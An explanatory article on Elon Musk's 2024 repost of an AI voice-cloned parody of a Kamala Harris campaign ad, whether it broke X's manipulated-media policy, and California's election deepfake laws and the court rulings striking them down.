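# Elon Musk's repost of the altered Kamala Harris video and X's synthetic media policy

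## The altered video, Musk's repost and Newsom's response

On 26 July 2024, Elon Musk, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), posted an altered campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president of the United States and the likely Democratic presidential nominee. In the video, a synthetic imitation of Harris's voice plays over real footage and mocks her and President Joe Biden. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, had uploaded it to X that morning with the label "parody", which Musk omitted. Within three days, Musk's post had about 130 million views by X's count, and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, had promised a law against such videos.

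Kohls's original post and Musk's repost show the same video. Whether either counts as deceptive depends on which definition is used. X had its own rule against misleading media, the California legislature was considering two bills on election deepfakes, and in February 2024 X and other technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections.

A voice clone is AI-generated speech that sounds like a particular person reading text the user supplies. A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Kohls's video fits this definition because of its soundtrack. Some people use the word more narrowly. NBC News, in *Elon Musk retweets altered Kamala Harris campaign ad* (2024), described it as generally meaning misleading content that uses AI. Under this narrower definition, but not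 the broader one, calling the video a deepfake implies that it is misleading.

### What Kohls changed

The Harris campaign released the real advertisement, "We Choose Freedom", on Thursday 25 July, a few days after Biden left the race. It runs 79 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2024), with Harris narrating over Beyoncé's song "Freedom". In the transcript, *Kamala Harris Launches Her Campaign for President* (2024), she opens by asking what kind of country Americans want to live in. She then speaks of people who would choose chaos, fear and hate, while the ad shows Donald Trump and his running mate, JD Vance.

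Kohls kept the "Harris for President" branding and many of the pictures, including shots of Harris speaking to crowds. He removed Trump and Vance and added images of Biden, as the New York Times noted in a report that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran as *Elon Musk shares manipulated Harris video, in seeming violation of X’s policies*. He also added authentic older clips of Harris, including a rambling part of a speech about the passage of time. He took out Beyoncé's song and all of Harris's original narration.

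In its place, the cloned voice says that Harris is the candidate because "Joe Biden finally exposed his senility at the debate". It calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" because she is a woman and a person of colour, and says that anyone who criticises her is therefore sexist and racist. The voice also admits to not knowing how to run the country and describes Biden as a puppet of the "deep state", a supposed hidden government. Some of this was close to ordinary campaign talk. Republicans had spent the previous week calling Harris a "DEI candidate" (for diversity, equity and inclusion).

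Kohls put the words "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" in the text of his X post and in the title of his YouTube upload. The video itself contains no such notice, as Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, pointed out in the group's *Letter to Elon Musk and X*. This mattered because a label in the text of a post is lost when somebody else shares the video under a new caption. YouTube also showed a disclosure that the video used AI, but Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety programme at Cornell Tech, wrote in his newsletter on Indicator that viewers had to click "more" in the description to see it.

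Kohls confirmed that he had used AI to make the soundtrack, and two specialists who examined the audio for the Associated Press agreed that AI tools had generated much of it. The agency's fullest account is *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, which ABC News published.

### The repost

According to Weissman's letter, Kohls posted the video at 9:23 in the morning and Musk reposted it at 7:11 in the evening, nearly ten hours later; the New York Times put the gap at eight hours. Musk captioned it "This is amazing" and added a laughing emoji, his only hint that the video was a joke. Experienced X users could have clicked through to Kohls's post and found the parody label, but nothing in the caption directed them to do so, as Swenson (2024) observed in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*, an earlier version of the Associated Press story.

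Kohls had roughly 80,000 followers on X. Musk had nearly 192 million, according to an Agence France-Presse report in the Jamaica Observer (2024), and had endorsed Trump earlier that month. By Sunday afternoon, 28 July, the repost had 119.9 million views. By around noon Eastern time on Monday 29 July it had passed 129 million, and by about 6 August it had passed 134 million, as reported in Mother Jones' *Elon Musk's X Is Under Scrutiny for Disinformation Targeting Kamala Harris* (2024). These figures are X's own counts of views, not of individual viewers.

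Figures for the original post vary more. On 29 July, Quartz reported 14.4 million views, while Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk shares deepfake ad of Kamala Harris on X* (2024) reported just over six million. The number was probably rising fast, since Musk had started directing people to Kohls's post the night before. Even using the higher figure, Musk's unlabelled repost accounted for about nine in ten of the two posts' combined views.

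On the Friday night, several users tried to correct the post by proposing notes through Community Notes, X's system in which users write context for posts. One proposal, quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk shares manipulated video of Kamala Harris*, described the video as AI-generated, stated that Harris had never spoken the words, and warned of the danger to people who cannot tell such material from reality. Others wanted to mark the post as manipulated. X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and none was showing by Sunday afternoon. Mantzarlis attributed this to a "partisan food fight" among the contributors.

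Late on Sunday, Musk issued a clarification by pinning Kohls's labelled post to his profile and joking, with a pun on an invented professor's name, that parody is not a crime. He did not add the label to his repost, so users who came across it in their feeds still saw the video without one. By then, the repost had about 120 million views, compared with 134 million in early August.

X as a company appears never to have commented on the repost. It did not respond to Agence France-Presse, and neither X nor Musk immediately responded to NBC News. The repost still had no label on Monday morning and was still up in the first week of August. That same week, X labelled a different Harris deepfake, posted by an account that copies Trump's Truth Social posts, as "manipulated media" about a day after Mother Jones asked about it. Musk's post seems never to have received a similar label or a Community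 Note, although the press paid less attention to it after early August and a later change could have gone unreported.

### Would anyone have believed it?

Harris campaign spokesperson Mia Ehrenberg told the Associated Press that Americans wanted what Harris offered and "not the fake, manipulated lies of Elon Musk and Donald Trump". Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator who had sponsored federal bills on AI in elections, warned that if X left the post unlabeled, it would allow a whole election season of faked voices and images, regardless of which party they helped.

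The experts the agency consulted disagreed about whether viewers would think the video was real. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the cloned voice "very good" but expected that most people would not take it for Harris. Weissman said, "I'm certain that most people looking at it don't assume it's a joke." He argued that people would be ready to believe the script because it repeats things they had already heard about Harris. Mantzarlis sided with Farid. He doubted that anyone, or at least anyone a warning label would have influenced, had really believed Harris would call Biden a deep-state puppet. He thought the clip was closer to a meme than to misinformation.

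Kohls answered in a YouTube video early on Monday 29 July that the altered video was obviously a parody, with or without a label. The Decoder's *Elon Musk shares AI-faked video of Kamala Harris on X without disclaimer* reports that he had also posted on X that Musk probably never imagined anyone could mistake it for a real advertisement.

These are all guesses about what viewers thought, and none of the people making them offered a survey or an experiment. Weissman had campaigned for regulation of generative AI, and Kohls was defending his own work. Farid's argument is more interesting because it does not depend on anyone being fooled. He argued that hearing the message in Harris's own voice makes it more powerful, even for a listener who knows that she never said it. If he is right, a parody label would clear up the confusion but would not remove that effect.

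### Newsom's promise and the bills already in the legislature

Newsom responded on X on Sunday 28 July with a screenshot of a headline about Musk's post. He wrote, "Manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal," and said he would sign a bill to that effect "in a matter of weeks". Musk replied that parody is legal in America and attached the original video.

Both of California's election deepfake bills were introduced before Musk reposted the video, although some accounts credit the video with prompting the legislation. Assembly Bill 2839, by the Democratic assemblymember Gail Pellerin, concerns people who distribute deceptive election material. It passed the Assembly on 22 May, two months before the video existed, according to the legislative history in Plural Policy's *AB 2839* (2024), and a Senate committee had scheduled a hearing on it for 2 July. Its companion, Assembly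 Bill 2655 by Marc Berman, places duties on large online platforms. That bill was also pending when Newsom posted, and the legislature had been in recess since early July, so neither bill could have been introduced in response to Musk. Fox Business' *Newsom signs election ‘deepfake’ ban* nevertheless described the video as having triggered the legislation. The federal judge who later heard Kohls's challenge wrote that the legislature had enacted one of the laws in response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

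Newsom's spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, would not name the bill the governor had in mind, but told the Sacramento Bee that the administration was working on legislation "already going through the legislative process". The Bee reported, in a story that GovTech carried as *Newsom Signals Intent to Sign Anti-Deepfake Legislation*, that Pellerin's office had not discussed her bill with the governor's. Pellerin did use the video as an argument, calling it a concrete illustration of the technology's power. But the lawmakers had been worried since at least January 2024, when robocalls used a cloned Biden voice to tell New Hampshire residents not to vote in their state's primary.

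The video may have changed the bill's timetable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024), the staff analysis for the July hearing, records that the bill was not an urgency measure. An ordinary California bill of that session would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, too late for the presidential election. By the time the bill reached Newsom, it was an urgency measure that would take effect as soon as he signed it. Legislators therefore made the change after the July analysis, and given the recess they probably did so in August, when the video was still recent. This timing suggests that the video influenced them but doesn't establish it, since the approaching election was reason enough to hurry.

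The older state law would not have applied to Musk's post, because it covered deceptive media about a candidate only in the 60 days before an election. Musk posted the video 102 days before the 5 November election. Pellerin's bill lengthened the period to 120 days.

The Senate passed AB 2839 on 29 August. Newsom signed it on 17 September 2024, along with AB 2655 and a third bill that requires disclosures in political advertisements made with AI, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024). He signed them on stage in San Francisco at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, where he said he would have objected just as much if the target had been Trump. He presented the bills as an answer to Musk. The Washington Examiner reported that he wrote on X, referring to the July repost, "I just signed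 a bill to make this illegal in the state of California."

Within hours, Musk shared the video again, this time with the words "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY." He wrote that the governor had made a parody illegal in violation of the Constitution, and added, "Would be a shame if it went viral." He did not mention that AB 2839 exempted parody if it carried a prescribed disclosure. Kohls also objected to the disclosure requirement, and on the day of the signing he sued California's attorney general and secretary of state in federal court. That case eventually led to AB 2655 being struck down.

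## Whether the repost broke X's own rule on manipulated media

When Musk posted the video in July 2024, Newsom had not yet signed the September laws, but X already had a rule about altered media. X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), the version that applied that month, bars users from sharing what it calls misleading media, meaning fabricated, altered or decontextualised material that "may deceive or confuse people" and cause harm. It is less clear that Musk broke this rule than several commentators thought, because a breach depends largely on how many viewers mistook the video for a real advertisement, and nobody seems to have measured that.

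### The rule in force in July 2024

Under the policy, X could label or remove a post that met this test:

- the media is "significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated, or fabricated", or
- the user has shared it deceptively or with false context, and
- it is likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm.

The test is ambiguous because it mixes "or" and "and". It could mean that a post must always be likely to cause harm and must also involve either alteration or deceptive sharing. It could also mean that alteration is enough by itself, and that the harm requirement applies only to deceptive sharing. The first reading is probably right, because the second would forbid many harmless deepfakes and fits badly with the policy's opening sentence, which covers only media that may both mislead people and lead to harm.

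The signs of alteration that X lists include the simulation of a real person, especially with AI, and "overdubbed audio" that fundamentally changes the meaning. X also considers whether the context in which a user shared something could confuse people or suggests an intent to deceive them, for instance by presenting a staged event as real. The serious harms include threats to physical safety, mass violence, voter suppression and attempts to silence someone. Confusion about a public issue, such as health, immigration or "social and political stability", can also count as serious harm.

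X's policy exempts memes and satire, "provided these do not cause significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". It also exempts edits that only add commentary, opinions or reactions.

X reserves removal for posts that are likely to cause serious harm. If a post only has "a potential" to cause widespread confusion about a public issue, X may label it, warn people before they share it, limit its reach, or turn off likes, replies and reposts. X may also lock or suspend an account that keeps spreading harmful misleading media. The policy uses "may" for all of these measures short of removing a post, so X could find a breach in such cases and take no action.

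### Applying the rule to the two posts

Kohls's video easily meets the description of altered media. He replaced Harris's entire narration with a clone of her voice, which is both overdubbed audio and an AI simulation of a real person. His caption called the video a parody, which leaves slight room to dispute the word "deceptively", but none of X's signs of alteration depends on a caption. The commentary exemption doesn't apply, because it covers edits that only add commentary, and Kohls replaced Harris's words with his own.

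The original post is fairly safe under X's policy because it is satire and had the word "PARODY" in capitals next to the video. Some people may have missed the label, but it is hard to argue that the post caused significant confusion about whether the advertisement was real.

X exempts satire only if it doesn't cause significant confusion. The case against the repost is that Musk shared the altered video with a far larger audience than the original post had and left out the parody label, which was the clearest safeguard against confusion.

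One defence of the repost is that Musk's caption, "This is amazing", asserts nothing false. X promised not to act against media shared with opinions that "do not advance or present a misleading claim" about its context. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deceptive sharing, although X also considers whether the context "could result in confusion", and a caption that explains nothing could cause that. But the rule covers altered media as well as media shared deceptively, so an altered video with an innocent caption still breaks it if the video is likely to cause enough confusion.

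The better defence is that the script is too absurd to confuse anyone. It has Harris call herself a diversity hire who knows nothing about running the country, which no real candidate would say. If viewers recognised the absurdity, the satire exemption protects the repost regardless of its caption.

X was never likely to remove the repost, because a mocking advertisement three months before an election does not fit any of the serious harms in its policy well. The realistic question was whether X should have labeled it.

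Leiden University's *Does Elon Musk have to abide by his own code of conduct* (2024) states outright that the post violated X's rules because such content is allowed only with a clear disclaimer. The policy contains no such clause. A disclaimer makes confusion less likely, but omitting one is not automatically a breach. TechSpot reported that Alex Howard, director of the Digital Democracy Project at the advocacy group Demand Progress Education Fund, also called the post a violation. Others were more cautious. The New York Times headline in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald called it a "seeming violation", and a commentary in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech's Self-Regulation* (2024) said Musk had "ostensibly violated" the policy.

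Hardly anyone seems to have argued publicly that the repost complied with the rule, and those who doubted that it had fooled viewers were mostly making a different point. The technology newsletter Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* found it "fairly self-evident" that the video was a parody, but still criticised Musk for posting deepfakes on a network he owns. Mantzarlis, writing in Indicator, thought the video suggested that AI election content would be "dumb rather than dangerous", but still counted the missing label as another failure by technology platforms to keep their promises to mark AI-generated material. His view is consistent because he wanted AI content labelled whether or not it misleads, but X's policy provides for labels on media that misleads.

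### The evidence on whether viewers were confused

There appears to be no published survey or experiment testing whether people who see this video think it is real. Farid and Weissman disagreed about what most viewers would believe, but the rule doesn't require a majority. Mekela Panditharatne, a lawyer at New York University's Brennan Center for Justice, argued that one audience may quickly recognise a parody that another takes seriously, especially if it matches what they already think of the candidate. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded an organisation that detects deepfakes, thought that with more than 130 million views, some users were bound to find the repost "informative" if not "genuine". Truthout's *Elon Musk Shared Fake Video of Kamala Harris* (2024) quotes both.

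Etzioni's arithmetic is hard to dispute. If one view in a hundred led to a mistaken belief, that would be about 1.3 million views. It is unclear whether this would count as "widespread" or "significant", because X defined neither word.

The voice in the Harris video would probably have convinced many people on its own. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a cloned voice to belong to the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. This is compatible with Farid's expectation that most people would not believe the Harris video. The experiment tested whether people can recognise a clone by its sound, while viewers of the video could also judge by what the voice was saying.

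How well a ridiculous script protects people from being deceived probably depends on their politics. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments in 2020, with 5,724 respondents, in which people were more likely to doubt a scandal if it reflected badly on their own party. This supports Panditharatne, and to some extent Weissman, who thought the script played on familiar attacks. But the researchers' invented scandal was meant to be credible, unlike Kohls's script.

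*I know it's a deepfake* (Lu and Yuan, 2024) is the research closest to the difference between the two posts. In two experiments, 2,808 Americans watched deepfake parodies of politicians talking about climate change, with or without a disclaimer about AI at the start. The disclaimer significantly affected whether people understood the video and recognised it as a parody. So labels can matter even for parody, contrary to Kohls's claim that his video was obviously a parody with or without one. The result doesn't apply neatly to his video, because a notice before a video is harder to miss than a word in the caption, and his script may have been broader comedy than those in the study.

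The episode itself offers some weak evidence about whether viewers believed the video was real. Fact-checkers at ABC10, a Californian television station, thought it worth establishing that the video was not a real Harris advertisement, which suggests they expected some people to wonder. Kelani and Lepadatu (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence, misinformation and political polarization*, studied deepfakes of the 2024 election on X and the comments beneath them. They found satire, anger and partisanship, but did not set out to measure what the audience believed.

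The repost therefore very likely confused some people, though the extent is unknown. There is a reasonable case for a label, since X could apply one if a post merely had the potential to cause widespread confusion. But the evidence doesn't justify being certain that the repost was a violation, as some people were, because the policy exempts satire unless it actually causes significant confusion.

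The rule also does not obviously cover the harm Farid had in mind, the added force of an attack in Harris's own voice, since this is neither confusion nor one of the serious harms on X's list. A study described by PsyPost supports him. It found that deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the footage was fake, and that fact-checks reduced belief in the videos without repairing the damage. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.

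### Who decides

X interprets and enforces its own policy. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), which state law requires, explains that software flags posts that may break the company's rules. Human reviewers then judge them, or X acts automatically if it trusts the software's prediction enough. Authors can appeal. X may also leave up a rule-breaking post that it considers to be in the public interest, but it then places the post behind a notice and limits its visibility. Nothing suggests that X treated Musk's repost this way.

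X's policy allows it to take no action when it can't reliably tell whether someone has altered a video, but it could hardly have claimed that here. Kohls had called the video a parody from the start and soon confirmed that he had used AI. X was still applying the rule to other users, including to another Harris deepfake in August 2024 after Mother Jones asked about it. To label Musk's July repost, X's staff would have had to rule against the company's owner, and the policy gave outsiders no way to challenge their inaction.

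Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, a professor of law and digital technologies at Leiden University, argued that the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, obliges X to be transparent about manipulated videos. He also argued that X's guidelines exist partly because of pressure from the Act. X's rule, however, is older than the Act, which dates from 2022. According to the university, Zwenne doubted that any European regulator would enforce the Act in this case and thought the matter was mainly one for the United States.

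### From Twitter's first version to the present rule

Twitter announced the rule in February 2020, more than two years before Musk bought the company. Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, and Achuthan, then a product manager there, reported that the company had received over 6,500 responses to its plans. Nearly nine in ten respondents would accept warning labels on significantly altered content. Far fewer supported removing all of it (55 per cent in the United States).

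That first version was stricter about labels. Twitter would add context to a tweet if it believed someone had significantly and deceptively altered the media, whether or not harm was likely. According to SiliconANGLE (2020), it would remove a tweet if the media was fabricated, shared deceptively and likely to cause harm. By April 2023, X had added "widespread confusion on public issues" to the possible harms and said only that it might add context.

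Twitter's early practice also suggests that an obvious joke could receive a label. In June 2020 President Trump shared a doctored CNN clip of two toddlers, with a false caption about a "racist baby". CBS News' *Twitter flags video shared by Trump of doctored CNN footage* (2020) notes that the clip later showed the children embracing and ended with a warning against fake news. The caption also misspelled "toddler", as Good Morning America pointed out. Twitter still labelled the video "manipulated media", and did the same to a doctored Biden clip that Trump shared that September, according to Snopes (2020). If Twitter's staff had applied the 2020 rule the same way to Musk's repost, they would almost certainly have labelled it.

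In 2025, X replaced the policy with a section of a broader page, *Authenticity*, dated April 2025. Manipulated media now breaks the rule only if a user has "shared [it] as authentic" and the alteration is deceptive, fundamentally changes the meaning, and can cause widespread confusion or another of the harms. X also replaced the exemptions for satire and commentary with a single sentence that allows users to share manipulated or out-of-context media "in non-deceptive ways".

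X Corp. told California that it had combined its older policies "without removing or changing any current policy language". But the comparison attached to the same report lists the satire exemption among the deleted passages and "shared as authentic" among the additions. X may have meant that the substance was the same. It made that more modest claim about its rewritten policy on illegal goods, saying that the language was simpler but the scope had not changed.

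Under the 2023 rule, an altered video that was likely to cause confusion could break the rule however the user presented it. Now the user must also have presented it as authentic. Musk never claimed that the advertisement was real, so he would have a better defence today, unless X treats posting a realistic fake without explanation as sharing it as authentic. The new rule is broader in one respect, because it covers media that "can" cause widespread confusion, whereas the old rule required that such confusion be likely. Kohls's labelled post would be allowed under either version. The policy page was still dated April 2025 in June 2026.

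The new page also omits labels from its list of sanctions, but X has since reintroduced them. By late January 2026 users had noticed a "manipulated media" tag beneath some posts and a warning when they tried to share them, according to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Musk promoted the feature on 28 January with the words "Edited visuals warning". PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) found no explanation of how X decides which posts to label, and noted that a manipulated photograph of an arrested protester, shared by the White House, had no label. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk teases a new image-labeling system for X* reported that X rarely enforced its rule against inauthentic media. It is unclear whether the tag would cover the Harris video even in principle, because the announcements refer to edited "visuals" and the video's main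 deception is in its audio.

X introduced its first requirement to disclose AI content on 3 March 2026, during the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. Nikita Bier, its head of product, announced that creators in X's revenue-sharing programme would lose their payments for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it, and permanently if they did it again. 404 Media (2026) reported that X would find offenders through Community Notes or through traces that AI tools leave in a file. Indicator remarked that X had for once "behaved like a normal platform", but called the statements around the policy hypocritical, given Musk's attacks on people who do similar work. The requirement does not cover campaign videos. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) reported that X was also testing a switch for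 users to mark any post as containing AI-made material, but had given no release date.

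## California's two election deepfake laws and how the courts ruled on them

Under X's policy, X alone decided whether Musk's repost was misleading media. The two California laws of September 2024 would have let others take a similar question to court. AB 2839 covers people who distribute deceptive election media, and AB 2655 covers the large platforms that carry it. Neither applied to the July posts because both took effect later, AB 2839 when Newsom signed it and AB 2655 on 1 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)*.

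John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled against both laws in August 2025. He found that AB 2839 violated the right to free speech and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

### AB 2839 and the people who post

AB 2839 prohibits knowingly distributing "materially deceptive content" with malice if it shows a candidate doing or saying something they did not do or say, and is reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2839 (Election Advertisements)* (2024), defines such content as media that someone has intentionally created or altered digitally so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Under the law, a person acts with malice if they know the content is false or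 recklessly disregard the truth.

The ban covers the 120 days before any election in California. For fakes about elections officials or voting equipment, it continues for 60 days afterwards. Candidates, campaign committees, elections officials and anyone who saw or heard the material may sue. They can ask a court to stop the distribution and to award damages, even from someone who only republished the material. They need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. A plaintiff who sues for damages and loses must pay the other side's legal fees. The law imposes no liability on platforms, so a plaintiff could have sued Musk but not X.

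Satire is exempt only if it carries a prescribed disclosure, which for a video reads "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." The disclosure must stay on screen for the entire video and be at least as large as any other text in it. The law also forbids knowingly republishing satire without the disclosure, and treats doing so as evidence of intent.

AB 2839 would have treated the original post and the repost almost alike. Both fell within the law's 120-day window, and both spread a video that Kohls knew was false and Musk had every reason to know was false. If the video would look authentic to a reasonable person, Kohls's label didn't meet the disclosure requirement, because he put it in the text of his post and didn't use the prescribed words. If the script was too absurd for a reasonable person to believe, neither man needed a disclosure. The label might still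 help Kohls if a court considered it when deciding what a reasonable person would think, although the law's definition concerns the media itself.

Musk shared the video again in the hours after the signing. This was a more direct challenge because the law had taken effect. The word "PARODY" in that post did not meet the disclosure requirement either. Nobody appears to have sued him over the post.

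### AB 2655 and the platforms

AB 2655, the *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024*, applies to platforms that had at least a million California users in the previous twelve months. It requires them to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive content and to answer each report within 36 hours.

The definition of materially deceptive content is nearly the same as in AB 2839. If a user posts a fake of a candidate in the 120 days before an election and the fake is reasonably likely to harm a candidate, the platform must remove it within 72 hours of a report. If the fake was posted earlier, up to six months before the election, the platform must instead add a label stating that the media "has been manipulated and is not authentic". The platform must also label some other deceptive election material. These duties apply only if the platform knows that the content qualifies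 or recklessly disregards the fact.

Candidates and officials who are unhappy with a platform's response can ask a court to order removal or labelling, but not to award damages. The attorney general and local prosecutors can do the same. Common Cause, an advocacy group that argued for the bill, gave the example of a deepfake that shows a mayor taking a bribe just before election day. That is a much easier case than the Harris video, because nobody would take it for a joke.

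Since Musk posted within the 120 days, the relevant duty would have been to remove the video. But AB 2655 exempts satire and parody, even without a disclosure, and doesn't define either word. If X's reviewers had judged the video to be satire, both posts could have stayed up without a label. Otherwise, X would have had to remove the reported copy and any identical copy it then discovered, including Kohls's labelled original.

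Even strict compliance might have come too late to matter. If someone had reported the repost as soon as it appeared, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on the evening of Monday 29 July. By noon that day, the repost had nearly all the views it would have by early August.

### Kohls's suit and the October injunction

Kohls sued on the day of the signing and asked for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while a case continues. Mendez granted it against AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, about five weeks before the election. He wrote that "most of AB 2839 acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

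Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California objected to the disclaimer requirement partly because he accepted that a disclaimer of the required size would have covered the entire frame of Kohls's video. He thought that narrower labelling requirements might be constitutional, and he left in force AB 2839's requirement that audio-only material carry a spoken disclosure at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings. That requirement did not apply to the Harris video, which has pictures.

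X Corp. filed its own suit against AB 2655 in November 2024. The video platform Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who posts political humour, also brought challenges. The court combined the challenges to the two laws.

### Why Section 230 defeated AB 2655

Section 230, enacted in 1996, forbids treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied. A platform is therefore generally not liable for a user's defamatory post, although a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints. Section 230 also overrides state laws that are inconsistent with this protection. Congress wanted, among other things, to encourage platforms to moderate content without risking lawsuits over their choices.

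Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that AB 2655 conflicts with Section 230. X and Rumble are online services and the deepfakes would come from their users, so the only dispute was whether AB 2655 treats the platforms as publishers. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), he reasoned that publishers decide what to take down, that adding a label resembles editing, and that the reporting system depends on the removal and labeling duties. He also held that the reporting system violates a clause that protects platforms when they give users tools to restrict objectionable material.

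The legislature had some warning of this. The state Senate's Judiciary Committee had predicted that opponents would "likely" challenge the bill under Section 230.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. California then agreed not to enforce it against any other platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment. Judge Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment.

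Section 230 might also have helped Musk himself, because it covers users as well as providers. If someone had sued him under AB 2839, he could have argued that the video was information supplied by Kohls. This question did not come up before Mendez.

### The judgment against AB 2839

Mendez gave his final ruling on AB 2839 on 29 August in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He considered the law viewpoint discrimination because it punishes fakes that harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election result, but not fakes that flatter a candidate or increase that confidence. He also objected that candidates and broadcasters faced more lenient rules than people like Kohls.

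Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a speech law. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

California argued that AB 2839 fell under existing exceptions to free speech, such as defamation and fraud. Mendez answered that fraud requires actual injury and that only the person harmed can sue for defamation, whereas AB 2839 requires only likely harm and lets almost any viewer sue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, supported the state by comparing AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

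Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He cited the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire and research suggesting that political deepfakes can affect how people vote and whether they trust the result.

California lost because it could have pursued its goal by less restrictive means. Mendez pointed out that people could already sue for defamation, breach of privacy or copyright infringement. The legislature could also have relied on fact-checking and public education, or written a narrower law, such as one limited to false statements about when and how to vote or one that only the harmed candidate could use. The plaintiffs' expert testified that Community Notes and Grok, the chatbot built into X, were already "scalable solutions". The state's expert replied that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract.

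The Harris video shows the weaknesses of these alternatives. No Community Note was showing on Musk's repost nearly two days after he posted it. A defamation suit would almost certainly outlast the election, and a law about voting procedures wouldn't cover the video. But strict scrutiny required California to prove that less restrictive methods would fail, and Mendez found that the state had not explored them before "jumping to complete censorship".

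### The disclaimer and the question the state would not answer

California also argued that AB 2839 left satirists free to speak as long as they added a disclosure. It asked Mendez to apply the more lenient test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, backed the state. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and he refused to apply the lenient test because the law would put the government's words into a creative work.

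His argument about the size of the disclaimer is convincing, but his broader claim is less so. Kohls had labelled the video a parody himself, which apparently didn't ruin it for his audience. California offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez thought that a label required only of satire would miss media "arguably more harmful" than jokes. This time he also struck down the audio-only requirement, which he had left in place in October.

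The state had the most trouble with the Harris video. California argued that genuine parody doesn't pretend to be authentic and so falls outside the law. Yet in 2024 it had told the court that a voter who saw the Harris video could have concluded "that it was real". Newsom had announced on the day he signed the bills that he had made the video illegal, but when Mendez asked at the August hearing whether AB 2839 covered it, the state's lawyer took no position.

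Mendez treated this as evidence that the law was unconstitutionally vague. He added that nobody can say objectively what harms a candidate's prospects, since a fake that offends one voter may please another. His judgment isn't entirely consistent about whether the law covers the Harris video. He found that Kohls's parody and others like it would violate AB 2839 without the prescribed disclaimer, but later wrote that the video "cannot neatly be categorized" as inside or outside the law. Either finding weakens the state's case, because a law discourages protected speech if it bans political parody or leaves people guessing what it covers.

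The injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, the three plaintiffs in that part of the case, so it doesn't cover Musk. It also restrains only the attorney general, the secretary of state and people acting with them, although AB 2839 relies heavily on lawsuits by candidates and ordinary viewers. Someone could still try to sue another person under the law, but would have to persuade a court that Mendez was wrong.

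### The appeal over AB 2655

In January 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655 (case No. 25-6138). X and the other challengers replied in March, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

The state argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because they must remove or label whatever meets the definition and so have no editorial discretion. It adds that they need not search for deepfakes on their own initiative, and that any penalty would be for disobeying a statute rather than for a publishing decision. X Corp. responds that Section 230 forbids taking away a platform's choice about what to publish. It also points to the duty to find copies of removed material, and argues that if Section 230 didn't cover penalties for breaking a statute, no platform could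 use it against any statute. X has the stronger argument on discretion, because a platform would still have to decide whether a video was satire or likely to harm a candidate, and a court could order it to reverse that decision.

X also stresses the scale of the work, since it carries about 170 billion posts a year and at least 866 people would count as candidates in California's 2026 elections. A platform can face a lawsuit for leaving a post up but not for wrongly removing one, which encourages it to remove too much. Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group on the challengers' side, makes the same complaint on behalf of Rumble.

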